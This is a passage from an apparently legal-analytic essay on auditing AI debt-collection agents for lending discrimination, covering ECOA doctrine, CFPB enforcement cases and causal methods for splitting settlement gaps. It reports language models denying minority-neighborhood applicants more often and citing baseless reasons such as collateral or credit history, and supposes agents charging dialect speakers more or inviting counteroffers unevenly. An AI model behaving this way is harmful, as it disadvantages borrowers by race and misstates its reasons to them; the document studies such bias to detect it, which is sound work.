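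The result can depend on how much of the conversation the auditor reruns. Suppose the agent doesn't ask about medical bills when a caller has a certain accent, and later makes a worse offer because the caller's hardship never came up. If the auditor changes the accent in the recording and has the agent redo only the final offer, the offer may stay the same, because the medical bills are still missing. The auditor would have to rerun the whole call to detect the effect. Tschantz draws the same distinction between a feature's direct influence on a model and its *total effect*, which includes everything that changes as a consequence.

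The total effect can be misleading too. An agent might open 3 points higher with people who have the accent and later concede 3 points more to them, so that those who bargain to the end pay the same as everyone else. A borrower who gave up after the first offer would still have heard worse terms because of an accent, though some definitions of proxy discrimination would count the agent's behavior as harmless.

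### How language models respond to signals of race

Recent evidence from lending is about mortgage decisions, not bargaining. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would treat the same applicant differently if the neighborhood changed. They used real 2023 applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had denied. All came from neighborhoods where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

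For each application, they found a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They then made a second version of the application, changing only the neighborhood's relative income and minority population. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and down payment stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs.

Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations (8,373 × 2 × 4 × 4). Each model had to approve or deny the loan and choose from nine standard reasons for any denial. The first set of instructions contained no warning about bias. The others told the model to comply with ECOA, to ignore the neighborhood's makeup, or to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority-neighborhood version, averaged over 15 combinations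 of state and group.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with ECOA | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1 denied 54.7% of the minority-neighborhood versions and 34.0% of the others. Telling it to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap by more than half, but the same instruction barely affected the finance model, a version of Llama-3.1 trained on financial material. The examiner instruction widened the gap in three of the four models. A lender therefore can't assume that telling a model not to discriminate will narrow the gap, and the instruction may even widen it.

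Mistral's stated reasons for denial look unfair, even though its decisions look almost fair. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, denials listed an average of 3.47 reasons in the minority-neighborhood version and 2.56 in the other. The reason "other" appeared in 51.3% of denials for the minority-neighborhood version and 7.7% for the other version, although these figures come from at most 78 pairs. A rejected applicant can do little about "other" because it identifies nothing to fix or dispute.

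Some of the other reasons had no basis in the application. In the same New York comparison, Llama-3.1 cited inadequate collateral in 39.7% of the minority-neighborhood denials and 25.4% of the others, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. In Georgia, the finance model cited credit history more often for Black neighborhoods (52.6% versus 45.9%), although it had no information about anyone's credit history. The models do not seem to have copied real lenders, who cite collateral less often for applicants of color than for comparable white applicants.

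Agarwal and colleagues conclude that anti-bias instructions make models more likely to give minority-neighborhood applicants the vague reason "other". Their counts support this for two of the three instructions. Without an anti-bias instruction, "other" was significantly more common for the minority-neighborhood version of the application in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The count rose to 35 with the ECOA instruction and 29 with the examiner instruction, but fell to 15 when the models were told to ignore the neighborhood.

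The study is weaker evidence about proxies because the prompt gave the percentage of minority residents, so the models did not have to infer race from neutral information. Using that figure against an applicant would be close to open disparate treatment, because the CFPB's official comments on Regulation B forbid discrimination based on the race of a property's neighbors. The applications also had no credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use.

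The finding about reasons still matters for bargaining agents. Two borrowers may both settle at 60% even though the agent accepted one borrower's account of a lost job and told the other that it could not verify the hardship. An auditor who compares only the percentages would miss this difference.

Researchers have told models the applicant's race in other studies too. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Thomas Cook and Sophia Kazinnik in which simulated mortgage applicants differed only in their stated race. The racial differences in how models treated them were larger than those in historical lending. In a 2024 study by Donald Bowen and others, GPT-4 Turbo also treated applicants differently by race across 6,000 applications based on real records.

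The best-known evidence on dialect is older and does not concern lending. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models were more likely to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, to convict them and sentence them to death. The same models gave much more positive answers when asked directly about Black people. A lender that only asks its agent about race could therefore miss a bias against speakers of a dialect.

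Voice agents can also make errors in speech recognition, before the language model reads anything. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognition has improved since, but Choi and colleagues found that strong accents were among the reasons some collection calls failed. If an agent misses a borrower's account of a medical emergency because of their accent and therefore offers no discount, the accent has caused the worse terms. This would be a matter of disparate impact rather than proxy discrimination, because the agent did not use the accent to predict anything.

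### Whether a learned association can be intentional

Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, a neutral criterion can violate ECOA only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected traits. Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more broadly. According to Tschantz, they call it disparate treatment when a decision maker chooses a feature because of its link to a protected trait, and a form of disparate impact when an ordinary learning algorithm picks up the feature because it improves accuracy. The CFPB reads ECOA as covering only disparate treatment, but an agent that learns to bargain from thousands of practice conversations is much more likely to produce disparate impact.

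Commenters on the rule argued that intent is especially hard to prove with AI models. The CFPB replied that neutral policies may still be unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate impact claims could burden the developers and users of AI. It said that if ECOA no longer covers some harmful policies, that is the result of Congress's choice.

A borrower could argue that the agent itself had intent. Tschantz sees no philosophical barrier to attributing intentions to nonliving things, and some researchers have tried to define intention for algorithms. An agent that is firmer with speakers of a dialect because that brings in more money behaves as if it had a purpose. The lender would answer that the purpose was to collect debts and had nothing to do with race. But a financial reason is not always a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could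 not make women pay more into a pension plan, even though women live longer on average. That employer had openly set contributions by sex, though, while the agent may have used only a speech pattern that nobody at the lender knew about.

A court would probably look for intent among the people who built and ran the agent. The borrower's case would be strong if the lender had told the agent to be firmer with Spanish speakers. It would also be fairly strong if staff found that the agent charged speakers of a dialect more, understood that the dialect stood in for race, and kept the agent because it collected more.

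A lender that never checked is in a less certain position. In discussing punitive damages under ECOA, the CFPB wrote that "even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior". A borrower could quote that against a lender that ignored obvious warnings, but the CFPB was not writing about proxies, and a court might not extend the remark to them. Without a doctrine like this, lenders would have an incentive not to check.

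The evidence needed to prove intent is also unsettled. Lenders asked the CFPB to say that statistical gaps alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the agency left the question to the courts. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that claims will need evidence such as emails and other documents showing intentional bias. That goes further than the CFPB did, but it may fairly describe enforcement. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

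For a bargaining agent, the relevant documents would include its instructions, its reward formula, the lender's test reports and any private reasoning it wrote before each offer. A note in that reasoning about a borrower's accent would be striking evidence, but the lender could argue that it did not determine the offer. The lack of such a note would prove little, because the models' stated reasons matched the facts poorly in the mortgage study.

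Weerts and colleagues explain that direct discrimination in European law, the counterpart of disparate treatment, does not require intent. A claimant can win by showing that a decision used a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. A court would not have to decide whether software can have intentions, but it would still have to decide whether a dialect is linked closely enough to race. Many Black Americans do not speak African American English, so a claimant might lose on that point.

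## Bargained terms and the search for a single practice to challenge

A disparate impact claim fails at its first step unless the plaintiff can name the practice that caused the disparity. This is easy when a lender has a minimum loan size but much harder when each borrower's terms are negotiated separately, because the lender can answer that it had no practice, only thousands of individual deals. Regulators faced this problem with human debt collectors and car dealers before lenders had AI agents, and they dealt with it by naming a decision the lender had made before any bargaining began.

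### American Express and the choice of collector

From at least January 2005 until August 2014, American Express Centurion Bank used one set of agencies to collect late debts on its mainland cards and another set for six cards it sold mainly in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The agencies worked for the bank, which still owned the debts. In a 2017 order, the CFPB reported the average share of the balance that customers paid to settle. The last column applies those shares to the $4,000 balance in the running example.

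| Cards and method | Average settlement percentage | Payment on $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Island cards, through agencies | 73% | $2,920 |
| Comparable mainland cards, through agencies | 55% | $2,200 |
| Comparable mainland cards, through letter campaigns | 42% | $1,680 |

The bank left the island cards out of the letter campaigns. The CFPB found that these differences harmed 11,544 customers.

Collectors presumably bargained with many of these people one by one, and some customers will have bargained better than others. The CFPB faulted the assignment of accounts to different agencies, which the bank decided for whole card products at once, so the CFPB's findings do not depend on those conversations. Because the bank assigned accounts by card and not by customer, this included the 7% of island cardholders who lived on the mainland in 2013.

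American Express had split the accounts because its international division ran the island cards and its US division ran the others. Puerto Rico's population is 99% Hispanic and that of the US Virgin Islands is 76% Black, so the split also largely separated customers by race and ethnicity. The CFPB found no intentional discrimination, so its 2026 rule would probably prevent it from bringing the same case today.

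American Express reported the differences itself and paid about $95 million to about 222,000 people for all the conduct in the order, which also covered fees, interest rates and credit limits. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB called the mainland accounts comparable but did not list the factors it had compared or explain why the island agencies collected more. Those agencies may have had stricter instructions, or their customers may have been able to pay more. In a lawsuit, the bank could have disputed both the comparison and the cause of the difference.

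A lender may give some accounts to an AI agent and others to people, or send Spanish calls to a different agent from English calls. An auditor can test either routing rule by comparing the results of each route, without judging how anyone negotiated.

### Ally and the dealers' markups

Ally Financial bought car loan contracts from more than 12,000 dealers. For each loan it approved, Ally quoted the dealer a minimum interest rate, the *buy rate*, which reflected the borrower's risk. The dealer could charge the customer up to 2.5 percentage points more, or up to 2 points more on longer loans and loans to borrowers with the weakest credit. Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest.

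The CFPB and the Justice Department analyzed more than 800,000 of these contracts from a single year. They estimated race with BISG and compared each group's markups with those of similar white borrowers.

| Group | Extra markup | Borrowers affected, 2011 to 2013 | Average extra interest over the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.29 points | 100,000 | More than $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 points | 125,000 | More than $200 |
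| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.22 points | 10,000 | More than $200 |

The CFPB named Ally's practice of letting dealers mark up the rate and paying them more when they did. Ally agreed in December 2013 to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties. It did not admit the findings, and American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry* reports that it denied the allegations. The order let Ally keep the markups if it checked for gaps every quarter and compensated borrowers when it found them. Ally could drop most of this monitoring if it paid dealers in a way that left them no discretion.

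When a lender uses a bargaining agent, the agent's permitted range of 40% to 80% closely resembles Ally's cap on markups, and a reward for collecting more closely resembles the dealers' pay. A plaintiff could identify the range and the reward as the practice being challenged without explaining any particular offer.

### The objections in Congress

No court ruled on the theory behind the Ally case. CFPB staff had warned of litigation risks but expected Ally to settle because it needed government approval for a restructuring, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Consumer Watchdog Pushed Discrimination Case on Vulnerable Firm*. The fullest criticism of the case is *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a partisan report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that quotes the CFPB's internal memos.

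The staff argue that dealers' discretion is not a practice of the lender, because dealers are independent businesses and a finance company cannot give them permission to depart from a rate they never had to charge. This is a fair description of car sales, but it leaves out that Ally set the cap and chose to pay dealers according to the markup.

They also object that the CFPB left legitimate factors out of its regression. In a later case against Toyota, the Justice Department answered for the agencies that the buy rate already reflected the borrower's credit risk and that dealers set the markup separately. As an expert witness in a case against Honda's finance company, the law professor Ian Ayres had argued more broadly that a disparate impact analysis should leave out any factor that has no business justification, because controlling for it hides the harm the claim is about.

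*Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III* (2017), by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, accepts Ayres's point for irrelevant traits such as eye color. But the staff say dealers spend more time finding loans for people with poor credit, so credit is a legitimate reason for a higher markup. In a 2014 memo about three other lenders, CFPB staff reported that controlling for credit tier, loan length and whether the car was new cut the gaps for Black and Hispanic borrowers by about half.

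Another difficulty is that Ally's gap was measurable only across all its dealers together, while each dealer separately made the decisions that produced it. In its own review, Ally flagged 21 of its roughly 12,000 dealers for possible gaps, and only two small dealers remained after it compared matched pairs of customers. This is weak evidence against widespread discrimination, because 800,000 contracts spread over 12,000 dealers is only about 67 each, and an average gap of 0.29 points would rarely stand out at a single dealer.

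Republicans also argued that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Richard Cordray, then the CFPB's director, replied at a 2016 hearing that regulators had applied it "hand in glove" with the Fair Housing Act for decades. In May 2018 the President signed a congressional resolution overturning the agency's 2013 guidance on car lending, as the CFPB notes in its archived announcement of the settlement.

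### What the courts require

The objection about discretion comes largely from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The plaintiffs sought to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million women over pay and promotions, which Wal-Mart left mostly to local managers. The Supreme Court held that the women could not sue as one class. It wrote that a policy of allowing discretion was "just the opposite of a uniform employment practice". The plaintiffs had not shown that managers across the company used their discretion in a common way, so evidence about one manager would prove nothing about another.

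*Dukes* was about who may sue together, and it did not overturn the Court's holding in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that disparate impact law can reach subjective decisions. But *Dukes* has made such cases much harder to bring. The CFPB's fair lending staff conceded in the 2014 memo that Wal-Mart's policy would be hard to distinguish from dealer markups. They added that borrowers challenging mortgage brokers' discretionary pricing had consistently failed to win approval to sue as a class.

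In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Fair Housing Act case, a Dallas nonprofit complained that a Texas agency approved tax credits for low-income housing disproportionately in minority neighborhoods. The Supreme Court said that a statistical gap is not enough to prove disparate impact and that the plaintiff must point to a policy that causes it. It said this "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for gaps they did not create.

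When the case went back to the trial court in 2016, the nonprofit lost on both points. According to the committee's Republican staff, the judge held that the agency's discretion was not a specific policy, and that the plaintiff had to prove that the policy itself produced the gap, "rather than how the policy is applied". The judge also found no proof of causation, because the nonprofit had not shown that a fixed points system would have changed the result, and developers' choices, local governments' preferences and federal rules could all have contributed. In a 2015 case against Wells Fargo, another trial court rejected a claim about poor monitoring of loan terms because it treated the complaint as one about the lack of a policy. A plaintiff may therefore lose if it complains only that a lender never audited its agent.

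These are trial court decisions, which other courts need not follow. They are also hard to reconcile with *Watson* if they mean that discretion can never count as a practice.

### The argument that one agent is one practice

AI agents give plaintiffs an answer to *Dukes* that Wal-Mart's employees did not have. The argument runs as follows.

1. The lender chose the agent and put every account through it.
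2. The same model, instructions and limits produce every offer.
3. Two borrowers therefore get different offers only because their accounts differ, because they said different things, or because the model's replies vary by chance.
4. A method that a lender applies to everyone is a practice, even if the results differ from person to person.
5. So the lender's use of the agent is a practice, and a plaintiff can challenge it if it causes a gap.

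The second and third premises distinguish an agent from Wal-Mart's managers. Each manager had separate reasons, and nobody could infer one manager's reasons from another's. In Yang and colleagues' notation for their debt collector, the policy π(a | s) is the same function for all borrowers, and only the dialogue s changes. Chance variation makes single offers less predictable but mostly averages out over 2,000 accounts.

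Credit scoring supports the fourth premise. Nearly every applicant gets a different score, yet lenders routinely test a scoring model for disparate impact as a single practice. The lender would reply that a score follows a fixed formula, while a language model asked to recognize "extreme hardship" may weigh a lost job differently depending on how the borrower describes it. On this view, the lender has only given the agent discretion, as a company might give a store manager.

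The reply is partly right, because a single model may not apply a single standard. But the way a given version of the model responds to different descriptions is fixed. An auditor can rerun the agent with the same account and the same words, see what it offers, and then change the words. No one could have done that with thousands of managers. The trial court's distinction in *Inclusive Communities* between a policy and its application is also hard to draw here, since no separate person applies the policy.

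No court appears to have decided whether the terms an AI agent bargains with different customers can be challenged as a single practice. The nearest ruling is in employment law. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, but the judge treated the software's recommendations as a unified policy affecting all of them. The decision came at an early stage, when the standard of proof is low, and Workday's software ranks applicants but does not negotiate with them.

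The argument is weakest at the fifth premise's condition that the agent causes the gap. In the running example, a single agent made all 2,000 offers, but each conversation also depended on what the borrower said. If group B would pay 6 points more under any collector because its members have more money, the agent did not create the gap. If group B pays more because the agent gives discounts only to people who ask, the agent's rule is still a cause, along with the borrowers' habits. A minimum loan size works the same way, since it harms minority neighborhoods only because houses there are cheap. The plaintiff needs evidence of what a different rule would have produced, which the Texas judge found missing.

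Naming the whole agent as the challenged practice can also be a tactical mistake. A lender can defend its use of the agent by pointing to everything the agent saves, but it would have to defend a policy of giving discounts only on request by itself. A plaintiff who has not yet seen the lender's records may have to start with the whole agent, though it would be sensible to narrow the claim once the instructions and transcripts are available.

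### Agents that change every week

If the lender revised the agent's instructions every week for 50 weeks, each version would handle about 40 of the 2,000 accounts. The lender could argue that each version is a separate practice. A single version would have only about 20 borrowers from each group, which is often too few for a gap of 6 points to be statistically significant.

The plaintiff's best answer is to name whatever stayed the same as the challenged practice. The weekly changes may have affected only the wording of messages, while the 40% to 80% range, the reward formula and the rule about asking for discounts lasted all year. The CFPB took this approach with Ally, finding that the markup policy had continued throughout the period even though thousands of dealers made their own decisions under it.

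Frequent updates to the agent can even help the plaintiff. If the gap was 1 point for months and rose to 6 points right after an update, with similar borrowers before and after, the update is the likely cause. That is better evidence of causation than a steady gap under an agent that never changed, but it depends on the lender keeping a dated copy of every version.

If nothing important stayed the same across versions and the gap appeared in some but not others, the argument for a single practice largely fails. The plaintiff would have to challenge particular versions, each with fewer borrowers and less money at stake.

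### Agents from different vendors

The committee's Republican staff give an example about car dealers that fits AI vendors well. One dealer has mostly Hispanic customers and marks up every loan by 2.5 points, but sells its cars for less. The other has mostly white customers and doesn't mark up its loans. A finance company that buys all the loans will find that Hispanic borrowers paid an average markup of 2 points and white borrowers 0.5, although each dealer treated all its customers alike.

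The running example could arise in the same way if the lender used agents from two vendors.

| | Settlement percentage for everyone | Group A borrowers | Group B borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1's agent | 63% | 200 | 800 |
| Vendor 2's agent | 53% | 800 | 200 |
| Average for group A | 55% | | |
| Average for group B | 61% | | |

Neither agent treats the groups differently, and an auditor who controlled for the vendor would report no gap. But group B still pays $240 more per person. In the staff's example, cheaper cars offset the higher markup, so every customer paid the same in total, but a debt settlement has no second price that could offset the difference.

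Whether the 6 points count against the lender depends on who chose the vendor for each borrower. Car buyers choose their dealers, which gives a finance company some reason to deny responsibility for the result, but people in debt do not choose their collector. If the lender decided which accounts went to which vendor, that assignment is the practice the plaintiff is challenging, as it was at American Express, and controlling for the vendor would remove the assignment's effect. If the lender had assigned accounts at random, each vendor would have had about the same mix of borrowers, and a difference between vendors could not have produced a gap between groups.

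### Agents built from several models

A voice agent may contain speech recognition software, a language model that conducts the conversation, and a pricing model that sets the lowest settlement the lender will accept on each account. The lender may also send small debts to a cheaper language model, and a plaintiff could name that rule as another practice to challenge.

Suppose the speech software often misses what group B's borrowers say about medical bills, and the pricing model lowers its minimum only for borrowers with a recorded hardship. Either better speech recognition or a pricing model that offered everyone the same minimum would remove the resulting gap, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the gap each part caused. The plaintiff could challenge either part, and each vendor could blame the other.

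Since 1991, Title VII has required plaintiffs in employment cases to show which particular practice caused the harm, unless the parts of the employer's decision process cannot be separated for analysis. In that case a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The rule does not govern lending, but courts might borrow it, as they did the three-step test. A lender would argue that the parts of a software system are easy to separate, since engineers can replace one model and rerun the calls. That is true, but a borrower would need access to the system to do the same.

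If the agent passes difficult cases to employees who can approve lower settlements, part of the gap may come from those employees' separate judgments, and the lender can raise *Dukes* again for those cases.

### Gaps in collection by people

To show that an agent caused a gap, it would help to know how large the gap was when people collected the debts. Researchers have documented racial gaps before and after the bargaining but have learned little about the bargaining itself. NCLC's *Racial Disparities in Consumer Debt Collection* (2022) cites an Urban Institute finding that 42% of borrowers in mostly nonwhite areas had a debt in collection, against 26% in mostly white areas. Those figures do not adjust for income or credit history.

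LaVoice and Vamossy (2019), in *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection*, studied court judgments, which let a creditor take money from a debtor's wages or bank account. They matched credit reports from 2013 to 2017 with federal mortgage records, which include race. Black and Hispanic borrowers were 39% more likely than white borrowers to receive a new judgment, after adjusting for credit scores, debts and other credit characteristics. Judgments are rare, so the absolute difference was about 0.05 percentage points a quarter.

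They then examined court cases in Missouri from 2004 to 2013. Majority-Black zip codes had 2.7 judgments a year per 100 people, compared with 1.3 in other zip codes. After adjusting for income, credit scores and similar factors, the rate in majority-Black zip codes was still 56% higher. Defendants there were less likely to have a lawyer (4% against 10%), but neither this nor the share of cases that defendants contested explained much of the gap.

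LaVoice and Vamossy roughly estimate that differences in wealth, which credit reports do not record, could explain the gap. This matters for auditing an agent because a lender's records will usually lack the same information. The national sample includes only people who had taken out a mortgage, and the study has no data on what creditors offered before they sued or how much anyone paid to settle.

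Cheng, Severino and Townsend (2019), in *How Do Consumers Fare When Dealing with Debt Collectors?*, used the random assignment of judges, some more likely than others to encourage settlement talks, to compare settling with going to court. Settling increased people's financial distress, probably because it used up their cash, and the effect was stronger among people with less financial knowledge. An auditor therefore should not assume that a group with more settlements received better treatment.

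The closest evidence on bias in human decisions comes from bankruptcy. Argyle, Indarte and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Disparities and Bias in Consumer Bankruptcy*, attribute at least 37% of a 16-percentage-point racial gap in case dismissals to discrimination. But bankruptcy judges and trustees are not paid to collect for one lender, so the figure is weak evidence of how much collectors discriminate.

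No published study appears to compare settlement percentages across racial groups while holding borrowers' circumstances equal. The American Express averages are the best public figures, but they cover only one bank and its agencies. A lender that replaces its collectors with an agent has better evidence in its own files. If group B already paid 6 points more when human collectors negotiated, the lender could argue that the agent did not create the gap, but it would then have to explain the earlier gap.

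## Which features of a conversation an auditor may control for

Fair lending law compares borrowers who are similarly situated, meaning alike in the respects that may lawfully affect their terms. Unlike lateness, a borrower's conduct in a negotiation depends partly on what the agent says. A borrower may name a lower figure because the agent asked for one, and the agent may have asked because the borrower sounded worried. Two borrowers may therefore have talked differently because they are different people or because the agent treated them differently. In the running example, the report shows a gap of 4 points or no gap, depending on whether the auditor controls for one feature of the conversation.

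### How one control removes the gap

Suppose that in each lateness band, the agent settles for 10 points less with borrowers who make a counteroffer than with those who don't. In group A, 80% of borrowers make one, and in group B, 40% do.

| Time late | Named a counteroffer | Did not | Group A average | Group B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 180 days | 58% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| 180 days or more | 48% | 58% | 50% | 54% |

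For the more recent debts, group A's average is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 68 = 60%, and group B's is 0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 68 = 64%. The older debts work the same way. The counteroffers therefore account for the whole 4-point gap between equally late borrowers. If the auditor adds them to the regression, the conditional gap falls from $160 a borrower to zero.

In this example the counteroffer is a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from group to outcome. Controlling for a mediator removes the part of the gap that passes through it (the *indirect effect*) and leaves the rest (the *direct effect*). Here the indirect effect is 4 points and the direct effect is zero.

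The zero shows only that the agent settled on the same terms with equally late borrowers when both had named a figure or neither had. It does not explain why group B's borrowers named a figure half as often.

### Two explanations for the same figures

Suppose the agent sometimes ends an offer by asking what the borrower can afford, and borrowers are much more likely to name a figure when asked. The table gives three invented sets of rates for group B, each of which produces exactly the settlements above.

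| | Group A | Group B, if it haggles less | Group B, if the agent invites it less | Group B, if both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent invites a counteroffer | 90% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Borrower counters when invited | 88% | 44% | 88% | 64% |
| Borrower counters without an invitation | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Borrower counters, overall | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the only difference is that group B haggles less, a disparate treatment claim is weak, because the agent responded the same way to the same conduct. Where the law still allows disparate impact claims, borrowers could instead challenge the rule of giving discounts only to people who name a figure. The lender might defend the rule by arguing that a counteroffer suggests the borrower cannot afford more.

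If the agent invites group B to make counteroffers less often, it has given group A help that it withheld from group B. Examiners already correct for unequal help when they compare mortgage applicants, and an auditor who controlled for counteroffers would do the opposite. The pattern would suggest disparate treatment if the invitations followed an accent, a name or some other sign of group membership, although intent would be as hard to prove as for any behavior a model has learned. If the invitations followed something neutral, such as the length of the borrower's answers, the claim would be for disparate impact. In either case the lender would need a reason for inviting some borrowers and not others to make a counteroffer, and explaining why it rewards counteroffers would not be enough.

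The right repair also depends on the explanation. Inviting every borrower would close the gap in the table's third column but slightly widen the one in the second, because group A makes more use of invitations.

A small difference in how often groups make counteroffers can also grow into a large difference in how often the agent invites each group to make one. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give the example of a company that hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones, then adopted a system that hires anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least half. The system hires every man and no woman, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. Something similar could happen if an agent learned to invite counteroffers only from borrowers it expected to make one anyway. Group B would then counter even less often in the next batch of transcripts, and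 an agent trained on them would be more likely to stop inviting counteroffers from that group.

### What the transcripts could show

The most useful evidence is how often the agent invited borrowers in each group to name a figure and how often those invited did so. If the agent invited 90% of one group and 40% of the other, and 88% of invited borrowers in each group named a figure, the auditor could largely rule out differences in borrowers' willingness to haggle as the explanation. The auditor should also look for statements that discourage a counteroffer, such as calling an offer final when the lender has authorized the agent to accept less, and for calls where the agent ignored a figure the borrower named.

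How often the agent invites counteroffers may mislead on its own, because the agent may be reacting to something the borrower said earlier. The opening turns are more informative, since the borrower has said little by then. Because a language model's replies vary randomly, the auditor can also rerun the agent many times from the same point in a call to estimate how likely it was to invite a counteroffer. Among borrowers who were equally likely to be invited, chance decided who was, so comparing those who were invited with those who were not shows how much an invitation changes behavior in each group.

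The auditor must also decide what counts as a counteroffer. Yang and colleagues quote a real call in which a debtor who cannot pay asks whether they could work out an arrangement, without naming an amount. Software that looks for a figure would record no counteroffer. If group B's borrowers more often ask indirectly, some of the difference in haggling between the groups comes from the auditor's definition, or from an agent that rewards only one way of asking.

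### The problem of controlling for later events

*Post-treatment bias* arises when a researcher adjusts for something that the treatment may have changed. In studies of discrimination, the "treatment" is the decision maker's perception of someone's group. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) describe a dispute over research on police violence, in which Dean Knox and colleagues had argued that studies limited to people the police had stopped could give misleading results because the stops may have been discriminatory.

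Gaebler and colleagues reply that a researcher can still test a later decision, provided the timing is clear. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the suspect. Racial bias may have affected the arrest, but the arrest came before the prosecutor formed any impression of the suspect's race. The researcher can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have treated the same report differently if it had described a suspect of another race. This tests only the charging decision, so finding no bias there does not rule out bias in the arrests.

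They add that one person can make both decisions. An officer may stop a driver after glimpsing the driver's skin color, then form a new impression from the name on the license. A negotiating agent makes such decisions at every turn, so an auditor can test them one at a time. The auditor could test whether the agent invites counteroffers equally, given what it knew at that point, and separately whether it concedes equally once someone has named a figure. In the running example, the regression that controls for counteroffers is a version of the second test and cannot replace the first.

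Even the second test needs an assumption. Among borrowers who reached that point with the same recorded facts, a borrower's group must be unrelated to the terms they would have received if the agent had perceived them as group A or as group B. Uneven invitations can violate this assumption. Suppose the agent rarely invites group B's borrowers to counter, so they do it only when they are desperate, while group A's borrowers counter as a matter of course. The average group B borrower who counters is then poorer and, by the lender's own standards, ought to settle lower, so equal average settlements of 58% would hide a second disadvantage for group B.

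Leaving out the borrowers who hung up causes similar trouble, because the agent's manner may have affected who did.

The auditor also has to decide how much of the earlier conversation to hold constant. Controlling for all of it would be a mistake, because if the agent sees only the account record and the borrower's words, two borrowers who match on both will get the same range of offers whatever their group. The comparison would find no gap for any such agent. It would not detect an agent that charged 5 points more to everyone who mentioned Social Security, because in every matched pair either both borrowers would have mentioned it or neither would. The auditor therefore has to decide which facts in the dialogue may lawfully matter, such as a lost job or an amount the borrower named, and control for those while leaving out features that may be standing in for a prohibited basis.

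### Dividing the gap by path

One branch of research tries to decide which features to control for by mapping the causal paths from group membership to decision and judging each one separately. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) explains the main definitions using college admissions. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that the decision would have been the same if the applicant's race, and everything race had influenced, had been different. *Path-specific fairness* allows some of that influence. In the paper's example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both an applicant's preparation and their standardized test scores. An admissions committee might accept differences due to preparation but reject differences in test scores that come from access to coaching.

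In a much-discussed case, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley had a lower admission rate than men, but the difference disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department, because women had applied to more competitive departments. According to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), Chiappa and Isaac label the path from sex to admission through choice of department as fair and any direct effect of sex as unfair.

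Controlling for a borrower's counteroffer makes the gap disappear, much as controlling for department did in the Berkeley admissions data. The Berkeley result is reassuring only if applicants chose their departments freely. If staff had steered women toward the competitive departments, few people would call the gap fair because department choice explained it, and a negotiating agent can steer every borrower it talks to.

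Path analysis can at least separate the effect of the agent's steering from the effect of borrowers' own choices. In the last column of the table above, both explanations are partly true. If the agent invited 90% of group B instead of 60%, the share of group B that counters would rise from 40% to 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 4 = 58%. Each extra percentage point of borrowers who counter lowers the average settlement by 0.1 points, so inviting both groups equally would remove 1.8 points of the gap.

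The same step measured from group A's side gives a different answer. If the agent invited only 60% of group A, the share of group A that counters would fall from 80% to 0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 8 = 56%, which is worth 2.4 points. The two figures differ because an invitation does more for people who are ready to use it. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, met the same problem when they audited AI systems that screen resumes, and they took the average of the two orders. Here that gives:

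- 2.1 points ($84 a borrower) through the agent's invitations
- 1.9 points ($76 a borrower) through the borrowers' own haggling

The calculation does not show which path is acceptable. Yu and colleagues assigned education and work experience to a "business necessity" path and names and addresses to a "redlining" path, but acknowledge that other assignments are possible. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) also leaves the choice to the field and its ethical standards.

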